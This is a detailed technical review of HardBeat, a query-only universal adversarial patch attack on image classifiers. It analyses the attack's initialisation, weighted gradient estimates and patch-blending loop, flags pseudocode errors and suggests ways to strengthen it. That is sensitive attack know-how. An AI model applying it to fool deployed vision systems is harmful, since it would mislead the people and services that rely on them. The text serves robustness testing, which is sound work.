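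Tao and colleagues favour extreme values because, they argue, evenly drawn numbers mostly fall between about 0.2 and 0.8, as in ordinary pictures, and the model may not be sensitive to such values. To test this, they drew starting patches both ways for the CIFAR-10 class pairs and plotted the ASRs. The clipped patterns had more high ASRs, and their whole distribution was higher. They compared only starting patches, and did not report how many pairs the full attack would have succeeded on from evenly drawn colours, or whether a range other than −4 to 4 would have worked better.

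Croce and colleagues also start with every colour value at either 0 or 1, but they paint whole squares instead of separate pixels. This start contributed to a better attack in their tests on single pictures. For universal patches, the version with squares did no better than one based on an older method that starts from vertical stripes. HardBeat's speckled start may therefore not be the best choice. A tester can easily compare it with squares or stripes, because only step 2 of stage one changes.

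### Do the 70% switch and the two-pixel range matter?

Tao and colleagues varied both settings on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many of the 90 class pairs had an ASR above each threshold.

| Switch to local search after | Neighbourhood | Above 90% | Above 80% | Above 50% | Above 30% | Above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (default) | 2 pixels | 7 | 11 | 25 | 40 | 60 |
| 50% | 2 pixels | 5 | 8 | 19 | 33 | 55 |
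| 60% | 2 pixels | 5 | 8 | 22 | 28 | 58 |
| 80% | 2 pixels | 4 | 9 | 17 | 37 | 55 |
| 70% | 1 pixel | 6 | 11 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| 70% | 3 pixels | 4 | 10 | 21 | 38 | 55 |

Tao and colleagues argue that the default does best because it avoids extremes. Switching early concentrates the search on a position that may be only a local optimum, while switching late uses too many queries on aimless sampling. Likewise, a one-pixel range is too narrow to explore well, and a three-pixel range can lead the search away from a good area. The explanation is plausible, but many of the differences are only one to four pairs, and here too they report no repeated runs.

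Such differences prove little. Suppose two settings are equally good and exactly four pairs pass the threshold in only one of the two runs. Each of these pairs is equally likely to favour either setting, so all four will favour the same setting one time in eight by luck alone. If more than four pairs differed between the runs and some cancelled out, a net difference of four is even weaker evidence.

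The table's largest gap above the 50% threshold, 25 pairs against 17, is harder to attribute to chance. If exactly eight pairs changed sides, all in the same direction, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If twenty did, fourteen one way and six the other, it would occur about 12% of the time. The published totals aren't detailed enough to determine how many pairs changed sides.

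Two features of the results suggest a lot of noise. Above 30%, the count goes from 33 to 28 to 40 to 37 as the switch moves from 50% to 80%, and the balance between early and late switching doesn't explain this zigzag. Both tests also use the same default run for comparison, so if that run was lucky, the default would look best in both. Tao and colleagues conclude that the settings have only a slight impact, which fits the evidence better than their explanation of each difference.

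Over three random seeds, Croce and colleagues' universal attack with squares reached 70.8% ± 1.3 and the one based on the older method reached 72.9% ± 3.6, so readers can see from the repeated runs that the gap is within the noise. A tester can do the same for HardBeat by running the default settings several times before comparing them with others. One run over all 90 pairs takes 4.5 million queries, which is practical on a local model but too expensive on a paid service.

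### When no starting pattern fools any image

For some class pairs, every random patch has an ASR of zero. All positions then tie in stage one, so its local search takes place around an arbitrary one. Stage two keeps noise only if it happens to flip an image. In the direction estimate that follows, every query returns the same answer, so the queries identify at most which changes didn't help.

The final ASR is near zero, as it would be for a model that resists the patch. To tell the two cases apart, a tester should log how many queries returned the target label during initialisation and how many different images were involved. If 100 patterns on 100 images never produce the target label, the chance of success per query is probably below 0.03%, by the 95% bound for independent trials. The tester should also run the attack images without a patch. If the model already labels one clean frog "bird",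 the starting ASR may be 1% even though the patch has had no effect.

The model's owner can next check the result by running a gradient-based attack with the same patch size. If that attack succeeds, the label-only search missed a weakness in the model. Tao and colleagues found that even an attack with full access had limited success on their near-zero pairs, and concluded that these pairs are inherently more robust. They suggest that more queries or a larger patch might help.

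The attacker can also start from a picture of the target class. *Copy and Paste* (2019) describes a label-only attack that cuts out the most conspicuous part of such a picture, pastes it on the image under attack, and tests up to 50 variants. One of the first ten usually worked. If every variant failed, the attacker could enlarge the piece or use the whole picture. HardBeat's patch can't grow this way. Tao and colleagues tried guiding the search with a target-class picture, but the results were not promising.

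A tester who attacks all 90 pairs can instead start from patches already finished for the same target class but other source classes. This takes fewer queries, at 100 to test each patch. Benz and colleagues found that noise made for one class often affects others, which gives some reason to expect a useful start.

### A starting pattern that needs no queries

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, argue that label-only attacks have neglected the starting point. Their own attack adds faint noise to the whole image, and it derives the starting noise from the image itself:

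1. Split the image into small blocks, and rewrite each block as a sum of wave patterns from broad to fine, as JPEG compression does.
2. Measure how much the strength of each wave pattern varies from block to block.
3. Draw random noise that is strongest in the wave patterns that vary most, and turn it back into pixels.
4. Keep only the sign for each number in the image, which gives a direction of plus and minus ones.

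None of these steps queries the model. The idea relies on classifiers being most sensitive to the wave patterns that vary most in clean pictures, but the strength of this link varies. For brightness, the correlation was 0.81 on one vision transformer but only 0.03 on ResNet-50, where it was above 0.9 for both colour channels.

The start still worked well on ResNet-50, where changing each pixel value by an average of 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1 was enough to alter the label, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise. On the vision transformer, with up to 500 queries, the full attack succeeded on 85.5% of pictures from this start and 70.5% from Gaussian noise. But the benefit depends on the search that follows. With an older search method, this start succeeded on 75.5% of pictures, no better than starting from a random picture (76.5%) or a direction of all ones (75.5%).

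An attacker would have to make several changes to use this start for a patch. They could simply replace each plus with 1 and each minus with 0, which gives colours as extreme as HardBeat's but in connected areas instead of speckles. The usual 8 by 8 pixel block is larger than the whole patch, so they would need smaller blocks; Liu and colleagues found that 2 by 2 blocks suited ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They would also have to average the measurements over all the attack images, because one patch must work on all of them.

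Targeting a particular class is a bigger obstacle. Liu and colleagues tested their method on untargeted attacks. They warn that it may not steer an image towards a chosen label, because it records how strong each wave pattern is but not how the patterns line up to form shapes. They suggest taking that information from a picture of the target class, but an attacker under HardBeat's threat model would have to obtain the picture separately.

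Whole-image noise can also be strengthened until the label changes, but a patch whose numbers are all 0 or 1 is already at full strength, so the new start can't guarantee a patch that flips at least one image. A fair test would replace the random colours in stage one with patterns made this way, keep the number of queries the same, and count how many of the 90 pairs begin with an ASR above zero.

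## Estimating which way to change the patch

After initialisation, HardBeat has a patch that may already give a few attack images the target label. It then has to improve the patch's 147 numbers, but a small change to any one of them rarely alters a label. HardBeat therefore changes all the numbers at once, at random and many times over, and estimates a direction for improving the patch from which changes coincide with the target label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) developed this kind of estimate in *HopSkipJumpAttack* for attacks that add faint noise to a single image. HardBeat makes a similar estimate for each attack image and adds a rule for combining the results.

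### The estimate for one image

HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) estimates a direction in four steps:

1. The attacker draws B random noises, u₁ to u_B. Each noise has one value for every number the attacker may change.
2. They scale each noise by a small factor δ, add it to the current image, send the result to the model, and write down the decision value y: +1 for the target label, −1 for anything else.
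3. They subtract the mean of the decision values, ȳ, from each of them.
4. They multiply each noise by its result from step 3 and average.

direction = 1/(B − 1) · Σ (y_b − ȳ) · u_b

The estimate therefore points towards the noises that worked and away from those that failed.

Suppose a patch has only two adjustable numbers, and the model gives the target label if the first number rises far enough. The second number has no effect, so the correct direction is (1, 0). The attacker tries four noises:

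| Noise | Decision value | After subtracting the mean (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | −0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | −1 | −0.5 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −1 | −0.5 |

The weighted noises add up to (1.5, −1.3), and dividing by 3 gives (0.50, −0.43), which is 41° from the correct direction. Skipping step 3 and taking a plain average gives (0.25, −0.65), which is 69° off. Three of the four noises happened to raise the second number, and most noises failed, so the plain average wrongly points toward lowering it. Subtracting the mean removes part of this error, and more noises would remove more. Chen and colleagues prove that the subtraction makes the estimate less erratic whenever the numbers of successes and failures are clearly unequal.

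HSJA also uses the noise samples that fail, which the Boundary Attack discards. In untargeted attacks on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that HSJA reached a median distance of 0.56 from the original image after 1,000 queries, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the medians were 0.13 for HSJA and 0.27 for the Boundary Attack.

### Why the boundary has to be close

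If every noise sample succeeds or every one fails, each y equals ȳ and the formula gives zero. The estimate therefore works only near the boundary between the target label and the other labels, where some samples succeed and others fail. Chen and colleagues' main theorem likewise covers only points exactly on the boundary, where the average estimate approaches the direction of the true gradient as δ shrinks.

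The patch must be very close to the boundary for random noise to change the label. In many dimensions, a random noise vector is almost at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand, so very little of its length points towards the boundary. Chen and colleagues bound the chance that a noise vector crosses the boundary, treating the boundary as locally flat. For a patch with 147 numbers and noise vectors of length 1, the bound is 0.7% when the boundary is 0.25 away and less than one in 200 million when it is 0.5 away. An attacker who starts slightly too far out will therefore see the same label on practically every query.

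HSJA deals with this by returning to the boundary before each estimate. It repeatedly halves the gap between an altered picture that has the wanted label and the original picture, which doesn't, until it is almost on the boundary. It then estimates the direction, takes a step, halves the step until the result has the wanted label, and starts again. HSJA sets the size of the noise based on the distance from the original, divided by the number of dimensions.

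None of this works for a universal patch, because it has no original to return to and therefore no distance for setting the size of the noise. The same patch may also be close to the boundary for one frog image and far from it for the next.

### Why the directions of many images cancel

Tao and colleagues object to the obvious extension, which is to estimate a direction for each of the hundred attack images and average them, because they say most of these directions cancel. For example, if making a corner of the patch redder helps with one frog and making it greener helps with another, the average leaves the corner unchanged.

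Sometimes cancelling is right, because no change to the corner would help with both frogs. It does harm when one image deserves more attention than the other. For example, the first frog may already get the label "bird" by a wide margin and would keep it if the corner turned green, while the second is close to flipping. A plain average can't account for this, because it gives both directions the same weight.

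A second difficulty is that each estimated direction is mostly noise. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the ideal case, in which the noises are at right angles to one another and each label correctly shows whether its noise helped. With q noises and d dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient averages (2(q − 1)/π + 1)/d. For a patch of 147 numbers, the typical error is about 78° with 10 noises, 62° with 50 and 37° with 147, where 90° would mean that the estimate contained no information. Averaging over many images reduces the error only to the extent that their true directions agree.

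Tao and colleagues' results fit this account. When they used 100 attack images instead of 10 on CIFAR-10, the number of class pairs with an ASR above 30% fell from 14 to 8 for their adapted version of HSJA but rose from 19 to 40 for HardBeat.

### HardBeat's weighted version

HardBeat gives each attack image an importance weight that depends on how its decision values have changed since the last round. Tao and colleagues set this out as Algorithm 3. For each attack image, it goes as follows:

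1. Add b random noises to the patch, clip every number to between 0 and 1, and paste each version on the image (lines 5 to 9).
2. Query the model and take the mean of the b decision values, called w (lines 10 and 11). It is 1 if every version gives the target label and −1 if none does.
3. Subtract the w stored for this image in the previous round. Call the change Δ (line 12).
4. Turn Δ into a weight. If Δ is positive, the weight is exp(Δ), divided by 5 if w is now exactly 1. Otherwise it is ln(Δ + 3) (lines 13 to 19).
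5. Estimate the direction. If the decision values are mixed, this is the average of (y − w) times the noise, as in HSJA. If they are all the same, it is w times the average noise (lines 20 to 24).
6. Stretch or shrink the direction to length 1, multiply it by the weight, and store w for the next round (lines 25 and 26).

Adam, a standard optimiser, uses the average of the hundred weighted directions to change the patch. It keeps a running average of recent directions and adapts the step size separately for each number in the patch, so the overall length of the direction matters little compared with the relative sizes of the weights.

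Tao and colleagues added the special case in step 5 because the HSJA formula gives zero when all labels agree, which would waste those queries. If all the noises worked, HardBeat moves towards their average, and if all failed, it moves away from it.

In an example with three images and ten noises per image, the number of noises that give the target label on the first image was one last time and is three now. On the second image, it rose from nine to ten. On the third, it stayed at zero.

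| Image | w before | w now | Δ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | exp(0.4) = 1.49 |
| Second | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | exp(0.2)/5 = 0.24 |
| Third | −1 | −1 | 0 | ln(3) = 1.10 |

Suppose again that the patch has two numbers, and that the directions for the three images are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). With equal weights, the first two cancel and the average is (0, 0.33), which comes entirely from the third image, the one that no noise could flip. With HardBeat's weights, the average is (0.42, 0.37). The first image outweighs the second, as intended, but the third still contributes 0.37, nearly as much as the 0.42 that remains from the first two.

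The weight measures whether an image's score has been improving, not how good the new direction is. An image has more influence on the next step if its score rose in the last one and less if it fell, down to zero for a drop from 1 to −1. HardBeat therefore concentrates on images where the attack is already making progress, which makes sense when the aim is a high ASR and it doesn't matter which images are fooled.

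### Where the printed rule departs from its purpose

The weights do not always behave as Tao and colleagues describe. The following is a reading of the published pseudocode, and the actual program may differ.

An image that improved very slightly gets a weight just over 1, which is less than the ln(3), or 1.10, given to an unchanged image. It gets more weight than an unchanged image only if it improved by more than about 0.094. Since w moves in steps of 2/b, improvements smaller than this are possible only with 22 or more noises per image. Images that got worse by up to 0.28 also keep a weight above 1. Using exp(Δ) for every image would remove the jump between unchanged and slightly improved images, since it gives 1 for an unchanged image and falls smoothly to 0.14 for the largest possible decline.

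Tao and colleagues divide by 5 for fully fooled images (w = 1) because the directions of images that are already misclassified can overwhelm the others. But the division applies only when Δ is positive. An image whose w was 1 last time and is still 1 has a Δ of 0, so it goes to the other branch and gets the full 1.10. The printed rule therefore divides by 5 only in the round when an image's w reaches 1. The rule should test for w = 1 before it tests Δ.

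When every noise fails on an image, the labels don't show which noise was better. The average of the noises is then a short vector in a more or less random direction, but step 6 scales it to length 1 and gives it a weight of 1.10. If 90 of 100 attack images are in this state, their directions mostly cancel, but their sum still has a length of about 10. The other ten images, each with a weight of 1.49, would add up to a length of about 15 if their estimates agreed perfectly, but with only ten noises per image the total will be much shorter.

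Clipping makes these directions less random. If one of the patch's numbers is already 0, noise can only raise it. When all the noises fail on an image, HardBeat moves away from their average, which would lower the number, but clipping keeps it at 0. Such an image therefore tends to leave extreme colours unchanged and adds random movement only to the numbers in between. When all the noises succeed, HardBeat moves towards their average instead, which shifts extreme colours towards the middle.

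The mean decision value is an estimate, so Δ varies by chance. If the true value stays at 0 and the attacker uses ten noises, Δ will typically be off by about 0.45 in either direction, which is enough on its own to produce a weight of 1.57. The weights therefore partly reflect luck in the previous round. HardBeat also sometimes starts a round from an earlier or blended patch, in which case Δ compares two different patches instead of measuring progress.

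Some further details look like slips in the paper:

- Line 2 sets up the stored values of w inside the function that HardBeat calls afresh in every round. Taken literally, this would erase them each time, and Δ would never measure a change since the last round. They have to survive from one call to the next.
- Line 8 recovers the noise by subtracting the original image and the current patch from the patched image. Because the patch replaces the pixels under it, this leaves the covered pixels in the result with a minus sign. They drop out when the labels are mixed, since the values of y − w add up to zero. For a hopeless image they don't, and the patch would drift towards the pixels it covers. The correct noise is the altered patch minus the current one.
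- The text gives the noise as u · exp(u − 1), with u drawn evenly between −1 and 1. This runs from −0.14 to 1 and averages 0.14, so it would mostly brighten the patch. An absolute value is probably missing in the exponent. Either way, one number can change by up to the full range from 0 to 1, though Tao and colleagues say the noise should be small.

Tao and colleagues released their code, with the main functions in a single file, so a tester can settle these points by reading it. Anyone who reimplements the attack from the paper should decide each point deliberately and report the choice, because a version that erases its history or drifts towards the covered pixels could make a weak model look robust.

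### Do the weights help?

In an example from Tao and colleagues, the cat-to-dog pair on CIFAR-10, the attack ended at an ASR of 20.9% with the ordinary estimate and 80.1% with the weighted one. They chose to show this single pair, so the results over all 90 pairs matter more. The table gives the number of pairs above each threshold for the full attack and for versions with one thing changed.

| Version | Above 90% | Above 80% | Above 50% | Above 30% | Above 10% |
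|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardBeat as published | 7 | 11 | 25 | 40 | 60 |
| Without importance weights | 2 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 36 |
| Failures count as 0 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Failures count as −0.1 | 6 | 8 | 19 | 30 | 47 |
| Fully fooled images not divided | 5 | 9 | 26 | 37 | 59 |
| Divided by 4 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 39 | 60 |
| Divided by 6 | 6 | 9 | 25 | 40 | 58 |

Removing the weights substantially weakens the attack. The fall from 7 pairs to 2 above 90% could be partly due to chance, but the fall from 25 to 9 above 50% is twice the largest gap between the settings for placing the patch. The paper does not specify whether the test removed only the weights or also the rule for images whose labels all agree and the rescaling to length 1, so the test shows that the component as a whole matters but not which part of it does.

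The divisor makes almost no difference. Tao and colleagues explain the results as a balance: too small a divisor lets the fooled images dominate, and too large a divisor removes their influence. But with no division, the count above 50% is as good as with the default divisor, and the count above 20% is better (51 pairs against 46). This is roughly what we would expect if, as the pseudocode implies, the division applies to each image for only one round at a time. A version that divides every time would be worth testing.

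Tao and colleagues recommend a value of −1 for failures because 0 wastes the chance to try other directions. Under the printed rule, however, when some noises succeed and others fail, replacing −1 with 0 halves every y − w, and rescaling to length 1 then undoes the halving, so the direction stays the same. The replacement does stop hopeless images from contributing, since all their values of y − w become zero. It also halves Δ, which brings the weights closer together. A value of −0.1 has nearly the same effects as 0.

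If the program matches the pseudocode here, two conclusions follow. First, a gap of six pairs can evidently arise from chance or trivial differences, because the versions with 0 and −0.1 are almost the same attack, yet one has 19 pairs above 60% and the other has 13. Second, the hopeless images seem to help, because leaving them out lowers the number of pairs above 10% from 60 to 50 or fewer, which is strange if their directions are random. Clipping may be the reason, since these images hold extreme colours in place, and Tao and colleagues found that extreme colours made better starting patches. Nobody has tested this explanation. One test would be to leave out the hopeless images while keeping −1 for everything else.

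### Later attacks that measure a distance

Weighting noises by their decision values and averaging them is still standard practice. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses the same formula without subtracting the mean, but adds the noise to the input of an image generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture. This leaves the attacker fewer numbers to estimate. The reduction would be smaller for a patch, which already has only 147 numbers.

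Most other progress since HSJA has been in the search procedure built around the gradient estimate. Many of these methods, such as Cheng and colleagues' method, look for the direction in which a single image needs the smallest change to switch labels.

In *TtBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) mix the current direction with the estimated normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary. They increase the normal's share until the distance to the boundary returns to its value before mixing, then use two thirds of that share, which they found to be close to optimal. They also detect when the search is stuck in a local optimum and move it out. The two-thirds rule depends on how the distance to one boundary varies with the mixture, so a patch attacker, who has a hundred boundaries and no distance measurement, can't use it. The attacker could try several step sizes along the estimated direction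 and keep the one with the highest ASR, but each trial takes 100 queries.

Xu and colleagues use another query-saving method that needs a distance. To test whether a slight change in direction is an improvement, they keep the distance fixed and send one query. If the image still gets the target label, the boundary is no further away in the new direction. This test doesn't work for patches, because a patch has no such distance to hold fixed.

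One could measure how easily the patch changes each image's label by finding how transparent the patch can become before the original label returns. But this works only for images whose label the patch already changes at full strength, and those are the images on which the patch least needs to improve.

### Ideas that could carry over to a patch

Xu and colleagues' attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a second point that accumulates past movement. It estimates the direction at a place between that point and the current one, slightly ahead of the current one. This central idea doesn't depend on distance. Under standard smoothness assumptions, the remaining error shrinks as the inverse square of the number of steps. Their attacks, including a version that also uses information from other networks, needed fewer queries than 13 earlier methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. HardBeat already gets some momentum from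 Adam but estimates its direction at the chosen patch, so looking ahead would be a small change to the program. The guarantee would not carry over, because ASR changes in steps and is flat between them. HardBeat would also have to reset the accumulated movement whenever it jumps to an earlier patch.

Xu and colleagues also make their noises exactly perpendicular, so that no two test overlapping directions. For a patch with 147 dimensions, this would reduce the typical error from about 51° to 37° with 147 noises, but by less than a degree with ten, because ten random noises are already almost perpendicular.

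Liu and colleagues study attacks that skip the averaging. RayS, the best known, starts from a direction of plus and minus ones, flips the signs in one block at a time, and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. They prove that, given enough queries, this kind of search approaches the signs of the true gradient, which a well-known white-box attack uses directly. Their theorem also shows that guessing a useful direction gets much harder as the number of dimensions grows. For a whole CIFAR-10 picture, an attacker needs on the order of 10 trillion random guesses to have an even chance of finding a direction with a cosine of 0.1 to the gradient. By the same formula, a patch of 147 numbers needs only a handful. But a direction with a cosine of 0.1 is only weakly aligned with the gradient, and reaching 0.5 would take quadrillions of guesses even for the patch.

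Liu and colleagues' remedy for large pictures is more useful to a patch attacker than the theorem. If some numbers in a block should rise and others should fall, flipping the whole block produces gains and losses that offset each other. They call this gain cancellation. Something similar happens when HardBeat averages over images, but here it happens between the pixels of one image. They avoid it by changing connected areas that already share a pattern instead of cutting the picture into equal pieces. HardBeat draws its noise independently for every number. If neighbouring pixels in the patch tend to need similar changes, noise that shifts small groups of them together would leave fewer numbers to estimate and so give a better direction for the same number of queries. It is unclear whether they do in a patch as small as 7 by 7 pixels, but a small experiment comparing the two kinds of noise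 on a dozen class pairs would answer this.

### When every noise fails

Better averaging can't help if no noise ever produces the target label. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for targeted attacks on single images. It compares a picture of the target class with the image under attack and builds a direction from the signs of the differences, with plus one where the picture's pixel value is higher and minus one where it is lower. On CIFAR-10, 38.7% of these directions reached the target class at some strength, compared with 21.5% when the picture came from another class. On ImageNet, the figures were 10.1% and 0.5%.

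Using more varied directions also helped. Yuan and colleagues generated sets of 200 directions by adding noise to the target picture or replacing it. At least one direction worked in 98% of the sets whose directions were very different, compared with 73% of the sets whose directions were much alike. A single direction from a varied set was hardly more likely to work than one from a uniform set (40.3% against 38.1%), so the gain came from the varied directions being less likely to all fail together. The full attack rotates, crops or recolours the target picture, tests each resulting direction with one query, and passes the first that works to the search used in RayS. With 5,000 queries per image and a maximum change of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, it reached the target on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 51.8% for HSJA.

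The final search shortens a distance, so it doesn't carry over to patches, but the first stage could. A patch attacker could cut a patch-sized piece from each of many target-class pictures, subtract the current patch from each piece, and use the differences as noises alongside the random ones. These differences would at least contain something of the target class. Tao and colleagues' own attempt to guide HardBeat with a target-class picture helped little, but they describe it in one sentence and mention only one picture. In Yuan and colleagues' ImageNet tests, using 30 target pictures instead of one raised the success rate after 5,000 queries from 40.2% to 77.4%.

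Yuan and colleagues' directions will probably help less with a patch, because they change every pixel of one image, while a patch changes fewer than 5% of the pixels and has to work on a whole class. The one-query test would also need to change. If a candidate patch flips three of 100 attack images, testing it on ten of them chosen at random would miss all three about 73% of the time. It would be better to try new candidates on the images that earlier patches flipped most often, and to measure the full ASR only for candidates that flip at least one of these images.

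## Returning to earlier patches and blending them

Every direction estimate needs a patch to start from. HardBeat stores each patch with its ASR, so it can return to an earlier one or blend two of them instead of always continuing from the latest. Tao and colleagues describe this choice in Algorithm 1, the attack's main loop.

### One round of the main loop

The store begins with the patch from the initialisation. Each round then goes as follows:

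1. Shortlist: HardBeat takes the four stored patches with the highest ASR.
2. Draw: it picks one of the four at random, with a probability proportional to its ASR.
3. Compare: it divides the drawn patch's ASR by the current patch's ASR and caps the result at 1. Call this P.
4. Decide: it draws a random number u between 0 and 1. If u is at most P, the drawn patch replaces the current one. Otherwise the current patch stays.
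5. Blend: if the drawn patch has replaced the current one and u is also at most 0.5, HardBeat picks a "neighbour" from the store and mixes the two. The new patch is α times the drawn patch plus (1 − α) times the neighbour, where α is a fresh random number between 0 and 1.
6. Update: it estimates a direction at the resulting patch, and Adam changes the pixels.
7. Measure: it tests the new patch on all the attack images and stores it with its ASR.

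The first five steps require no queries because they use only stored patches and ASRs. The table shows the resulting choice for three pairs of values.

| Current ASR | Drawn ASR | P | Stay | Move | Move and blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 60% | 0% | 40% |

In the first case, HardBeat stays if u is above 0.8, moves without blending if u is between 0.5 and 0.8, and blends if u is 0.5 or less. In the second case, where the drawn patch is better than the current one, HardBeat never stays.

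In the third case, if the drawn patch is at most half as good as the current one, HardBeat never returns to it unblended, because any u that passes the first test also passes the second. With a separate random number for each test, it would return to the drawn patch unblended 20% of the time and blend 20% of the time. Tao and colleagues don't discuss this, so it may be an unintended effect of reusing u.

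The shortlist affects the search more than P does. If the current patch is not among the best four, all four have an ASR at least as high, so P is 1 and HardBeat abandons the current patch. The search can therefore continue directly from a new patch only if that patch enters the shortlist immediately. Even when the current patch is the best so far, HardBeat often changes or replaces it. For example, if the current patch has an ASR of 0.50 and the other three on the shortlist have 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, HardBeat continues from the current patch unchanged in about 28% of rounds, returns to one of the other three unchanged in 22%, and blends patches in the remaining 50%.

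This makes HardBeat much greedier than a Metropolis walk, because it has only one round to get from its shortlist to a comparably good patch.

Anyone who implements the loop from the paper has to settle some details:

- The last line returns the latest patch, which may be a failed experiment. The attack should return the best stored patch instead, and the tester should measure it again on new images.
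- If every stored ASR is zero, steps 2 and 3 both run into the same 0/0 problem as a plain Metropolis walk, and the program needs a rule for this case.
- The pseudocode doesn't reset Adam's running average after a jump to an earlier patch. A tester could try both versions.

### How HardBeat picks the neighbour

For the blend, Tao and colleagues want a second patch that is both good and similar to the drawn one. They choose the stored patch with the highest value of

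ASR × (cosine + 1)/2

The cosine compares the two patches as lists of 147 numbers. It is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Adding 1 to the cosine and halving the result gives a similarity factor from 0 to 1.

But pixel values are never negative, so the cosine of two patches is at least 0 and the factor stays between 0.5 and 1. A patch with more than twice the ASR of another always ranks above it, however different its colours are.

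The factor varies even less in practice. Two unrelated patterns drawn with HardBeat's starting colours have a cosine similarity of about 0.46, which gives a factor of 0.73. An unrelated patch with an ASR of 0.42 would score 0.307 and beat a nearly identical patch with an ASR of 0.30. Patches from one attack all start from the same pattern, so their factors are probably even closer together. The rule will often just pick the stored patch with the highest ASR.

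Subtracting 0.5 from every pixel value before computing the cosine would largely fix this. Unrelated starting patterns would then have a factor of about 0.51, while identical ones would still have 1.

The published formula also doesn't exclude the drawn patch. A patch's similarity to itself is 1, so if the drawn patch has the highest ASR in the store, no other patch can score higher. If HardBeat followed the formula literally, it would then blend its best patch with itself and change nothing. Tao and colleagues' released code should show whether the program avoids this.

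### Why HardBeat is not an MCMC sampler

The ratio P comes from the Metropolis rule, but HardBeat is an optimiser, and its moves don't preserve the stationary distribution that MCMC sampling requires.

Steps 1 to 4 alone would make HardBeat visit better patches more often. If the shortlist always held the same four patches, and HardBeat neither blended nor updated them, it would visit each one in proportion to the square of its ASR, because both the draw and P favour good patches. A patch with an ASR of 0.50 would get about twice as many visits as one with 0.35.

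The rest of the loop breaks this balance. Blending moves the search to a patch whose ASR is unknown, and Adam then changes that patch without any acceptance test. Each good new patch also changes the shortlist, so the next move depends on the whole history of the attack.

Using history doesn't by itself rule out valid sampling, but it makes validity harder to prove. Łatuszyński and Rosenthal (2013), in *The Containment Condition and AdapFail algorithms*, discuss samplers that adjust their own rules as they run, and note that many reasonable-looking ones converge to the wrong distribution. Two conditions together are enough to prevent this:

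- Diminishing adaptation: the changes to the rule fade away, which is the usual remedy that Robert describes.
- Containment: the number of steps that the current rule would need to get close to the target distribution doesn't grow without limit.

In their example of the second condition failing, a walk between two states switches with probability 1/n at step n. Its chance of being in each state still approaches one half, but the waits between switches grow without limit. Łatuszyński and Rosenthal prove that when the rule settles down but containment fails, the sampler can end up arbitrarily slower than one that never adapts. *Ergodicity of an Adaptive MCMC Sampler under a Probability Bound* (2026) proves convergence under a weaker form of diminishing adaptation.

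These results don't apply to HardBeat, because they assume that each version of the rule would reach the target distribution if it were held fixed, and HardBeat has no target distribution.

Samplers that reuse past points have safeguards that HardBeat lacks. The method in *Single chain differential evolution Monte-Carlo for self-tuning Bayesian inference* (2022) builds its proposals from the more recent half of the walk. This half keeps growing, so each new point changes the proposals less than the one before. In HardBeat, one new patch can replace a quarter of the shortlist at any time.

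*Equi-energy sampler with applications in statistical inference and statistical mechanics* describes a method closer to HardBeat's, in which a walk sometimes jumps to a stored point. The stored points come from a second walk over a flatter version of the distribution, and the sampler proposes only those about as probable as the current point. Its acceptance ratio includes a factor that corrects for how often the second walk visits each point. HardBeat already favours good patches when it draws them, but makes no such correction.

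This doesn't harm the attack, but it means a tester can't estimate how common a kind of patch is from how often HardBeat visits it. The guarantees for MCMC also don't show that a longer run would find the best patch. Several runs from different starting patterns are a better check.

### Blending as crossover

HardBeat's blend is a standard operation in genetic search called arithmetic crossover. *Pure and Hybrid Evolutionary Computing in Global Optimization of Chemical Structures* (2015) gives the same formula for two parents but produces two children, the second with the weights swapped. HardBeat makes only one child and draws a new weight each time.

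Every number in the blend lies between the corresponding numbers in the parents. If a pixel's red value is 1 in one parent and 0 in the other, an α of 0.7 gives 0.7 or 0.3, depending on which parent α multiplies. Blending pulls colours away from the extremes wherever the parents disagree. Tao and colleagues chose extreme colours for the starting pattern because they worked better, but it is unknown whether losing them matters later in the attack.

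Other forms of crossover can produce children outside the range between the parents. Linear crossover, which the same survey describes, makes three children: the midpoint and one point beyond each parent. It then measures all three and keeps the best two. For parent values of 0.8 and 0.4, the children are 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2. A tester could try this in HardBeat, using 300 queries per blend, or draw α from a range slightly wider than 0 to 1, which needs no extra queries.

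Mixing only two parents can also reduce the variety of the candidates, especially in high-dimensional spaces, as *Pascal-Weighted Genetic Algorithms* (2025) warns. HardBeat is vulnerable to this because it develops all its patches from one starting pattern, and each blend lies on the straight line between two stored patches. If all the stored patches are in a poor region, only the updates can move the search out of it.

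### Do better patches lie between good ones?

Tao and colleagues justify the blend with a sketch of the loss surface. In the sketch, the attack has found two nearby local minima, and a deeper minimum lies close to the line between them. A blend lands near this deeper minimum, and the next direction estimate leads into it. They call the method ridge interpolation because they expect a ridge to connect the two minima.

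In their paper, Tao and colleagues describe the blended patch as a promising place from which to estimate a direction. In their conference slides, they make the stronger claim that interpolation between two close minima "yields a better trigger". A ridge between two minima has a higher loss than either, so a patch on it would at first be worse than both parents. The image of a ridge therefore fits the claim in the paper but not the one in the slides.

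HardBeat also never checks whether its stored patches are local minima. The best four could be successive steps toward the same minimum. Blending two of them would then usually give a patch between them in quality, which loses part of the last step's progress.

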